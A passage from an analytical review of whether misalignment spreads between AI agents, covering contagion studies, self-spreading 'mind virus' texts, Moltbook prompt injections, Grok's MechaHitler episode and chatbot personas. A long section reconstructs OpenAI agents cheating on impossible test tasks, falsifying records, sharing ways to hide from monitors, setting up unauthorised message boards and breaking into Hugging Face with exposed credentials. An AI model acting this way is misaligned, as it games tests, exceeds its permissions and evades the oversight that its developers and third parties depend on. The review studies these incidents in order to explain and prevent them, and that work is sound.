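| Llama-3.3-70B | +11 | +35 | +42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −8 | −7 | +9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 |

Chang and colleagues call this misalignment contagion, but the first column shows that a competitive game made two of the models answer more ruthlessly even without a misaligned player. The extra change with a malicious opponent is better evidence of contagion. It is large for Llama, at about 25 points, moderate for DeepSeek and close to zero for the other two.

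Repeating the system prompt increased the antisocial shift. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model's good conduct depends partly on traits its prompt never mentions, so repeating the prompt does not reinforce them. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt opened by telling the model it was a competitive game player. When the researchers added reminders of the model's own initial traits, such as treating others with kindness, the shift disappeared for DeepSeek and shrank to 10 points for Llama.

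The study does not test whether the change spreads further. The altered player never interacted with a new one, and it answered the questionnaire with the game still in its context. Unless it had written something down, a new session would presumably have restored its old answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that interacting with badly behaved agents can temporarily alter a model's behaviour, which is only the first step in spreading that change between models.

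In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) altered one agent's values and measured how the other agents responded across 56 values. The agents were much more susceptible on some values than on others, and how far a change spread depended strongly on which agents were connected.

In some simulations, agents' values change very little. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played people with given values through repeated conversations, and few of the characters drifted. With GPT-4o, 1.9% drifted on the stricter measure. But the study compares each character's first two conversations with its whole history, so a change at the outset would not count as drift. The values of the simulated population as a whole did end up distorted.

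Newer models do not necessarily hold their positions better. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave agents opposing sides on a policy question. Without input from other agents, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds, whichever of the five tested models it ran on. Once the agents could discuss the question, those running on GPT-4.1 kept their sides, while those running on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned theirs.

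Giving up an assigned opinion after hearing the other side may be a good quality in a model, so this result isn't in itself a sign of danger. But it is a problem for testing, because an examiner who questioned these agents one at a time would have found their views perfectly stable.

### A limited risk, and what could change it

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a "real but currently limited risk". Producing a text for a particular purpose takes a long search, and the text may not work on another model. Harmful texts have to overcome a model's safety training, so defenses against other attacks on that training also help here, and a short warning is easy to add. An attacker may also not need self-spreading text. In many teams of agents today, taking over one agent gives access to the machine they all share, and on an open social network, flooding the site with posts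 is simpler.

The last of these reasons could weaken as companies improve their security in other ways. A careful company will give each agent its own machine and only the permissions it needs. An attacker who takes over the agent that answers customers' emails then gains very little, unless that agent can influence another agent with access to the payments system. Persuasion between agents could then be the attacker's only way to reach such systems.

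The researchers also point out that nobody knows how the ability to persuade will grow compared with the ability to resist. Their agents had short sessions and nearly empty files, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents with months of accumulated notes, which might weaken a new text's influence or make it harder to detect. Every text in the study came from a deliberate search, so the study did not test whether a goal could arise and spread without one, as Mallen's argument requires.

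Removing a widespread text could also be difficult. The owners would have to reset most of the affected agents at about the same time, because any that remained could convert the others again. Suppose a company with 100 affected agents resets 95 of them. If the other five each talk to four clean agents and convert half, there are soon 15 affected agents. Judging by the Haiku results, adding the warning during the reset would prevent this if the text were of a kind the warning describes.

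## How OpenAI's agents passed on cheating methods through shared pages in 2026

In most experiments, researchers have either written the spreading text or run the search that produced it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI produced such text without anyone asking for it. While working on tasks set by OpenAI, they left one another answers, tools and requests for help on pages that nobody had meant them to use for messages. The two best-documented cases occurred on a message board inside OpenAI, where agents organised an attack on the company Hugging Face, and on a German wiki for programmers.

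### A message board for agents meant to work alone

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. After the attack, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its records on its premises for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mainly reconstructs the week from 7 to 13 July. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

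The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

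The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the program cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They got round their isolation by leaving notes for one another in an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

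On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of the tasks, and submitting it would have earned a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. This shared mistake shaped most of their work, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI did not run. Each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not come back to correct the others.

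### From reading the board to joining the attack

On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login credentials for the site. The next morning another agent, which called itself 38148c, started looking for some, probably because a third agent, MARB051, had told it to. 38148c quickly found credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and posted them for everyone. Early on 11 July, 19 hours later, it found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data.

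The original request was for access to a single dataset. The attack grew after another agent repeated 38148c's result and posted it. MARB051 judged this more important than its own project, switched to Hugging Face, sent out an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of agents followed that day, and some became coordinators who assigned parts of the attack to the others.

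Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues base the higher figure on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so later arrivals do not inflate it. Some of the 533 may have taken part only briefly.

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that did so in the busiest hour. It labelled every reason it found in their written reasoning:

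| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most seem to have joined without being ordered to. The most common reasons were about passing the test, but many had no clear idea how the attack would help. JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators, reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, so small differences between the rows mean little.

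### Scruples and persuasion

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

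Messages from other agents sometimes changed what an agent did. Several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another told it that it had little to lose, that the result would save hundreds of agents and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent noted a gut feeling against giving up its remaining budget, but concluded that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

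Such messages could also hold an agent back. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent, called 38148C, objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Agent 38148C was apparently the same one whose discovery had made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

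These cases bear on Mallen's argument that long-term goals are the most likely to spread. The July agents had tasks that would end within days, yet many shared discoveries that could not benefit them. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That successor became an important coordinator, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, which may explain this helpfulness. If so, short-term goals can also spread among agents that have learned in training to help one another.

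### How far to trust the reconstruction

The records of the board are nearly complete. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had, so the figures for messages and participants are fairly reliable. However, alerts and corrections sent between agents show that the agents sometimes confused who had written what.

The explanations of the agents' behaviour are less certain. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

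The terms of the investigation also limited it. OpenAI chose the dates, and the investigators agreed with the company on seven questions, most of them close to ones they had proposed in an earlier post. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, though the investigators state that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They had no access to the internal model and could not test how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

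### The German wiki and other public sites

OpenAI's agents had been posting on a public site weeks before the attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the researchers' timeline:

- 11 May: Agents make test edits on a wiki's practice page.
- 24 May: They begin posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers.
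- 2 June: A human moderator notices the posts and starts cleaning them up.
- 16 June: Activity surges, and agents make about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- 19 June: Agents notice the deletions and begin making backup copies of their pages.
- 22 June: The edits stop.
- 1–2 July: Agents return briefly with a different topic.

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published this reconstruction on 4 September. According to Reuters, Von Arx and Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the team used the wiki's edit history to rebuild deleted pages. Before the agents arrived, the wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years.

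News reports give different totals because they count different things. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports about 18,000 posts across the sites that the researchers examined, roughly 17,000 of which they suspected were edits by agents. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts carried 3,700 different names, or about five posts per name. The agents chose their own names, so the number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700.

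The agents that used the wiki were looking up information on the web under a time limit, and they left answers on it to save one another time. Fortune (2026) reports that they also exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that nothing about looking up facts invites an agent to break rules. A hacking test full of impossible tasks therefore cannot fully explain the July attack. Time pressure on ordinary work was enough for agents to set up a channel and share answers, but no one has shown that it was enough for them to organise an attack on the scale of July's.

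Researchers soon found more sites. Satter and Seetharaman reported more than ten on 9 September in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, and Fortune (2026) counted twelve. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI identified 18 that agents had used between May and July. These lists may overlap, so their counts can't simply be added together. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* describes the behaviour on these sites as closer in some respects to spam than to hacking. Volunteers were still finding new sites the day after the first of these reports, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

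It is unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. If agents that found answers on the wiki scored better, training would have strengthened whatever led them there. Later agents could then have started with the habit of looking there already in their weights, and needed the wiki only for the answers.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

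OpenAI had several early signs of the message board. A team noticed agents using one around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using an improvised board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI says that the leaders handling incidents did not see the significance of the agents' communication in early July. It acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

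Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July. The next day, it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in, and it then informed Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed the wiki posts only after outsiders had found them. On 5 September it acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards and said such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It admitted that it had not told the public and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour within weeks, SiliconANGLE reports. It also objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not seen the researchers' report before publication, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

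People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The company filed a report with European Union regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). Fortune reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled the US Congress while answering the EU. Later in September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a national health portal in June. CPO Magazine reports that the government did not learn of it until that month of September.

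A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. Leaving it out is reasonable if the report's only purpose is to explain the break-in, since the tasks and sites were different, but less so if the purpose is to explain why agents meant to work alone kept setting up message boards. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI left the wiki out of what METR and Redwood could investigate. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to use improvised boards since at least May, but the investigators could not follow this up.

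### Method, plan and willingness

A shared page can give an agent a method for doing something it already wants to do, a plan for which project to join and what part to play, or a willingness to do something it would otherwise have refused. Only a change in willingness resembles the spread of a harmful goal. An agent that copies a better way to cheat may have been just as willing to cheat before.

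The evidence that methods spread is strong, and in some cases the investigators could tell copying from separate invention. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent came up with the same idea, apparently without seeing the first mailbox. The next day, a third agent looked at someone else's mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would use this new convention, and created its own.

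Harmful methods spread in the same way. At least 96 of the transcripts contain signs that agents falsified small parts of their own records using techniques that other agents had shared. Three agents seem to have found such a technique before the version that caught on appeared, but at least two of them did not post easy-to-use code and instructions. Making the technique easy to use may have mattered as much to its spread as discovering it.

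Spreading methods this way was easier than the spread that Papadopoulos and colleagues failed to produce on their imitation of Moltbook. Agents there had no particular use for the instructions in the posts, whereas the July agents were already looking for what they found on the board. The messages also didn't have to survive repeated retelling. Every agent could read the original on the same board, so a useful message could reach hundreds of them without any agent passing it on.

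A plan probably spread as well. Agents on the board took on separate parts of the attack, asked for assignments and waited for permission to act. Hundreds of them are unlikely to have turned to Hugging Face on the same day by coincidence. But the idea of looking there could have come from somewhere other than the board. OpenAI found that agents in earlier, unrelated training runs had searched Hugging Face for missing files in May and used login credentials they found exposed online. The plan was also posted along with a method that had just been shown to work, so the appeal of either could explain the jump from 20% to over 90%.

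The messages' effect on willingness is the hardest to establish, because many of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat, and found the board through that search. If "tens of thousands" is taken literally, OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 that used the board were at most 6% of the total. If 6% of all the agents would have attacked Hugging Face when given a working method, and only those agents searched long enough to find the board, then nearly every agent on it would have joined the attack even if the messages had made none of them more willing.

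The better evidence comes from individual agents. One gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, one gave in to pressure and one dropped a plan because of a veto. OpenAI's list of the incident's causes likewise includes messages that made other models deviate from their goal. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and software used in its products. Since text in the context can make these agents so much less willing, other text could plausibly make them more willing. The evidence does not show how many agents changed in this way.

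Training makes it even harder to tell which behaviour spread between agents. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found rare cases in which agents had used improvised channels and training had rewarded them for it. Over one run that contributed to the main model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. In the notation used earlier, the board changed the context c of every agent that read it, but training had already changed the weights θ that they all shared. Some of what looked like spread in July was therefore many copies of one model acting on the same habit.

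It can be hard to tell whether a habit spread through training or had a local cause. Agents on the German wiki gave their backup pages names starting with "ZZZ", and agents on the July board started their messages with "zz". There are two explanations for the later prefix, and both could be true. Mowshowitz thinks it came from the wiki, in which case it probably spread through training. Wijk and colleagues give the local explanation that the prefix put messages at the top of the list that agents saw.

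### A comparison that could separate them

An experiment could separate the three by giving agents the same model, tasks and budget, and randomly varying what they can read. The experiment would have to use simulated outside targets.

| What the agents can read | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | How often they cheat, and which targets they choose, without help |
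| A working method, with no mention of other agents | The effect of having the method |
| The method and a plan that names a target | The additional effect of the plan |
| The method, the plan and messages from agents that have joined | The additional effect of other agents' example and persuasion |

Suppose that 5% of agents attack the target when they can read nothing, 60% when they can read the method, 65% when they can also read the plan, and 90% when they can also read messages from other agents. The method would account for 55 percentage points of the increase, the plan for five, and the other agents' example and persuasion for 25. If 90% attacked with the method alone, there would be little reason to think that the agents had made one another more willing to attack.

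The experiment should include tasks that agents can solve honestly. An agent that starts cheating on one of these after reading the messages has probably become more willing to cheat, because it did not need to. Removing the messages and giving the agents a new task would show whether the change lasted. If it disappeared, the danger would depend on the agent still seeing the board or on something it had saved in its memory.

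The published data do not allow a comparison with agents that had not used the board, because Wijk and colleagues received transcripts only of agents that had. OpenAI may still have records of many others, but these would not be a fair control group. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board if their tasks were harder or if they were allowed more reasoning, and both could also make an agent more likely to cheat without the board.

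Investigators could make a closer comparison using the existing records. They could pair agents that had the same model, task and budget but found the board at different times, then compare what the first did after reading it with what the second did during the same hours, before finding it. The paired agents would still differ in how persistently they had searched. Running the experiment on the original model would be more conclusive, but OpenAI has deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it.

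The German wiki offers even less evidence about willingness. The researchers had the agents' posts, but not their reasoning or what they did before reaching the site. In the posts, agents offered answers and asked for them, but the researchers could not tell whether an agent that used an answer had been reluctant to do so.

### What stopped the activity, and what stayed behind

No one has reported that agents copied a model's weights in either incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models in evaluations that OpenAI had started. OpenAI had permitted them to run but not to attack Hugging Face, and it could stop them without having to find copies on outside computers.

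Activity fell when the agents stopped running. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the eleven that investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI stopped the evaluations and disabled the parts of the service that agents had used for messages. Posts on the German wiki had already stopped on 22 June. Mowshowitz reports that visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses had looked at the site just before, which suggests that the company stepped in.

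Deleting the messages had been less effective. On 6 July, OpenAI had switched to a new copy of its internal service, which erased an earlier board. It restarted the evaluations the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were leaving one another messages again. They could not have learned this from the old messages, so they must have brought the habit from training or come up with the idea again, and deleting messages could not prevent either.

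Some of what the agents wrote also outlasted them. After 13 July, a later group found the surviving board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages to prove who had sent them. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the service. Nobody had given them the earlier agents' task or weights.

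## Evidence from public platforms: Moltbook, Grok and chatbot personas

OpenAI kept transcripts of its own agents' reasoning. On public platforms, agents and chatbots used by thousands of people can meet, which is closer to the conditions under which a text could spread widely. But outsiders mostly see only the posts, so they often can't tell why an agent posted something or whether an agent wrote it.

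### How agents used Moltbook

Moltbook, a site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. A typical agent ran on OpenClaw, where a scheduled "heartbeat" woke it at intervals of four hours or more. It browsed the site, decided whether to post or comment, and went dormant again. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, the agent's owner had written the files that set its personality and posting rules. Since OpenClaw agents can act on their owners' machines, an instruction in a post could have effects beyond the site.

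People could post too. The site required a CAPTCHA (a test meant to control who can post), but a person could solve it by hand or have a language model solve it. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

Wiz also found a serious security flaw in the site, whose founder had left all the coding to AI. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a database key, and nothing limited what a visitor could do with it. Anyone who found the key could read private messages and the login tokens of every agent. Wiz reported this on 31 January, and Moltbook blocked access to the most sensitive data that evening. But outsiders could still edit public posts, which Wiz proved by changing one. Moltbook blocked this too early on 1 February.

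Until then, an attacker could have inserted self-replicating text into posts that thousands of agents were reading. They could also have used the stolen tokens to post the same text from hundreds of other people's agents, so that it appeared to spread from agent to agent. Wiz does not report that anyone did this, but the possibility makes records of the site's first four days less reliable.

### What the agents were exposed to

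10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days, and the model labelled 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were "manipulative", a category that covers fear appeals and anti-human rhetoric and that 10a Labs says may be too broad. A smaller group, 1.48% of all posts, was malicious, and a security specialist checked these by hand. They included attempts to steal login details and to make agents run commands or install untrusted skills. Many appeared in ordinary discussions of how agents work, where an agent looking for technical help could come across them.

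Other studies give different figures. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites one that found 27% of 44,000 posts harmful, while Li cites another that found prompt injections in 2.6% of content. These figures don't conflict, because the researchers counted different things. None of them shows how many agents obeyed what they read.

Posts on Moltbook reached many agents but rarely started conversations. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that when one agent commented to another, the other rarely commented back. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site was largely a thin imitation of human social life. A text posted there would seldom have received the undivided attention that texts got in the chain of strangers.

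### Telling agents from people

Li used the timing of posts to try to separate agents acting alone from those that people were directing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should not. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group and 54.8% in the human-influenced group.

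Li checked the method using the shutdown that followed the security breach. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, well above their usual share. This fits Li's interpretation, since agents with attentive owners should return first.

But the method probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent woke every four hours and posted with probability p each time, without any human involvement, its score would be √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posted on a quarter of its wakings would score about 0.87 and fall in the unclassified middle range. An agent that posted every four hours for ten days, except for one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced, so the results depend on how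 the analysis treats the shutdown. A low score doesn't prove autonomy either, because a person can schedule a script to post regularly.

Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention outside the site, such as claims of consciousness and Crustafarianism, a religion with crustacean symbols. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes more cautiously that public traces alone can't settle how much of Crustafarianism came from people and how much from agents.

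### Attempts to spread text on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March for self-spreading text. They first removed posts mentioning a token that spammers had promoted heavily, which left about 700,000 posts. They then looked for phrases such as "repost this" and "modify your soul", and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the 35,000 or so posts that matched. About 2,000 posts, by only 400 authors, were attempts to spread something like a mind virus. To see whether any had succeeded, they looked for other posts with the same links, the same ten-word sequences or a similar meaning.

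The most prominent attempt was an invitation for agents to post about daily life with their humans in a forum called m/askmoltys. It included instructions to save this rule in memory and add the full invitation to all future posts, which made it self-replicating, much like the note about river poems. Seven accounts wrote the great majority of the posts, at such similar intervals that one person probably ran them all. Some other agents followed the instructions, but the forum soon went quiet after the seven accounts stopped posting.

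This shows that the invitation couldn't sustain itself. It might have travelled a little further than one hop, though Papadopoulos and colleagues saw no evidence of a second. Even if ten agents that accepted it had led five others to post, and those five had led two or three more, the forum would have emptied within a few rounds.

The religion Crustafarianism came closest to spreading by itself. One post urged agents to carry its message to Discord, Slack and their owners' social networks, and gave an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory. Other agents kept posting about the religion for a short time after its main promoter slowed down, but fewer than ten posts containing the command came from anyone other than that promoter. Crustafarianism was also popular with people online, so some of the activity may have come from owners who had read about it.

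Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no mind virus succeeded on Moltbook, despite several attempts. In their laboratory copy of the site, agents distrusted posts and the message got lost among unrelated material, which are likely reasons for the failure. They also agree with Li that people running bots seem to have produced much of the behaviour that looked spontaneous.

This evidence is useful, but it doesn't rule out rare successes. If each of the 400 authors counts as one independent attempt, the lack of any success suggests a success rate below about 0.75%. A rate of 0.5% would still produce two outbreaks in the next 400 attempts, on average. Few of these authors are likely to have refined their texts through the long searches that researchers used. The search for these texts could also have missed those without an open request to spread, and any that agents passed on outside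 Moltbook.

### Grok's instructions and its public replies

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on X, so both people and other copies of Grok can read its replies. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler.

xAI had changed its instructions twice in the preceding days. Over the weekend, it added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a separate software update accidentally brought back some old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The company said it had run experiments to find which instructions were responsible, and it named three lines. One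 told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, one told it to reply like a human and be engaging, and one told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering.

With that last instruction, a hateful post could draw a hateful reply. xAI said Grok had reinforced hate speech already present in a thread and had prioritized matching earlier posts. If one of those posts was Grok's own, its next reply could build on it. PolitiFact traces some of the antisemitic replies to a troll account that had mocked children killed in a Texas flood. The attention led users to share more of Grok's strange replies, the Daily Dot reports. xAI disabled Grok's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours.

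The MechaHitler name persisted after the instructions were gone. A week later, xAI said that its newest model, Grok 4, had no surname, and that when people asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up the MechaHitler meme. To fix this, xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok" (Willison, 2025).

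Redwood Research cites the episode as a case of a once-spurious trait spreading during deployment, and of AIs passing on misaligned tendencies through the internet, intentionally or not. But changed instructions explain most of what happened on 8 July without any spread. Copies of Grok that received the same new text could all have changed at once, without reading one another's replies. Two months earlier, Grok had briefly kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* In July, Grok sometimes made unprompted Nazi references, which are hard to explain as imitation of a hateful thread.

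The instructions may not be the whole explanation either. Some of the strange replies users shared dated from 5 July, before the software update. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* notes that many people doubted a new prompt alone could change a chatbot's personality so completely, and suggests that training data and Grok's tendency to identify with Elon Musk, xAI's owner, also contributed. Tests by the New York Times, described in The Decoder, found that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, though its answers on topics such as abortion still leaned left. So the instructions had a large effect, but training probably limited it. xAI's experiments are the best evidence on the cause, though its statement gives no figures.

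The surname case is better evidence of context-borne spread, because xAI had already removed the old instructions and Grok 4 picked up the name from text it found online. But the name spread mostly because people turned it into a meme, and xAI described a problem with one kind of question, not a general change in the model's goals. The episode therefore supports the claim that public text about an AI can revive an odd trait after the developer has removed its original cause, which is a narrower claim than Redwood's.

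### Personas that users carried between chatbots

In 2025 many people began posting online on behalf of chatbot personas that they believed had "awakened". *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) calls the relationship between user and persona parasitic when the persona harms the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Most of the personas began in ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, and many shared a quasi-religious interest in spirals and recursion.

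Users copied two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. Someone might find a seed online, paste it into ChatGPT, grow attached to the persona that appeared and help it write and post new seeds. Lopez tried a few seeds on the later ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. A "spore" is a record of one persona. A user can load it into a new conversation or another company's model to continue that persona, much as SOUL.md does for an OpenClaw agent. The chatbot itself often seems to have suggested moving to another model.

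Users also pasted messages back and forth so that their personas could talk to each other. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes one user who joked that they were being used as "copy and paste bots". In one exchange, the personas switched to base64, an encoding that few people can read unaided, so their users may no longer have known what they were passing on. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence.

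Lopez gathered the cases by hand from hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found few transcripts of the original conversations. The cases show that people copied such texts and that some personas moved to other models. They don't show how often a seed works, because people who try one and lose interest have little reason to post about it. The lack of a comparison group also weakens Lopez's list of risk factors, which includes heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism.

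The similarity between personas is weak evidence that users copied them from one another, because one model could have produced similar personas for many users separately. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find that others had the same "insights". Cases rose sharply at the start of April 2025, and Lopez suspects that an update to ChatGPT on 27 March caused this. They became less common after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August.

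*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. One possible prediction is that if users mostly copied seeds from one another, later seeds should contain odd phrases from earlier ones, and researchers could arrange them in a family tree. Seeds that a model had written separately for each user would share themes but few exact phrases.

A commenter on Lopez's post argued that users' beliefs explain the copying. In the commenter's view, people who think a text comes from a suffering, sentient being may spread it out of misguided altruism, and the word "parasite" obscures this motive. Lopez replied that good motives don't stop a persona from behaving like a parasite, and that the personas also inflated users' sense of their own importance. The commenter's point matters for predicting spread, because the rate at which believers share a seed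 is weak evidence of what agents would do with the same text without a person involved.

### The records that are missing

Each kind of observation leaves out something that investigators would need to establish spread:

| | What outsiders could see | What they would need | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Posts, accounts and times | What each agent read and saved before it posted, and whether its owner had prompted it | The agents' owners |
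| Grok | Public replies, published prompts and xAI's statements | The same questions run with and without the old instructions, the thread and the search results | xAI |
| Personas | Reddit posts, seeds and a few transcripts | Full conversations, including those of people who tried a seed and stopped | Chatbot companies and users |

Of the three, Moltbook is the best source for counting attempts, because researchers could search nearly all its public posts over a fixed period. It is poor evidence of cause, since two agents may post the same text because one read the other's post, both read a third agent's post, or one person runs both agents.

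xAI was in the best position to establish a cause, because it could change Grok's instructions and watch the result. A site like Moltbook could run a similar test by hiding a suspicious post from a random half of its agents. If agents that could see the post later repeated it much more often than the others, the post would be the likely cause, whether or not people were directing some of the agents.

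## What safety tests and company risk reports cover

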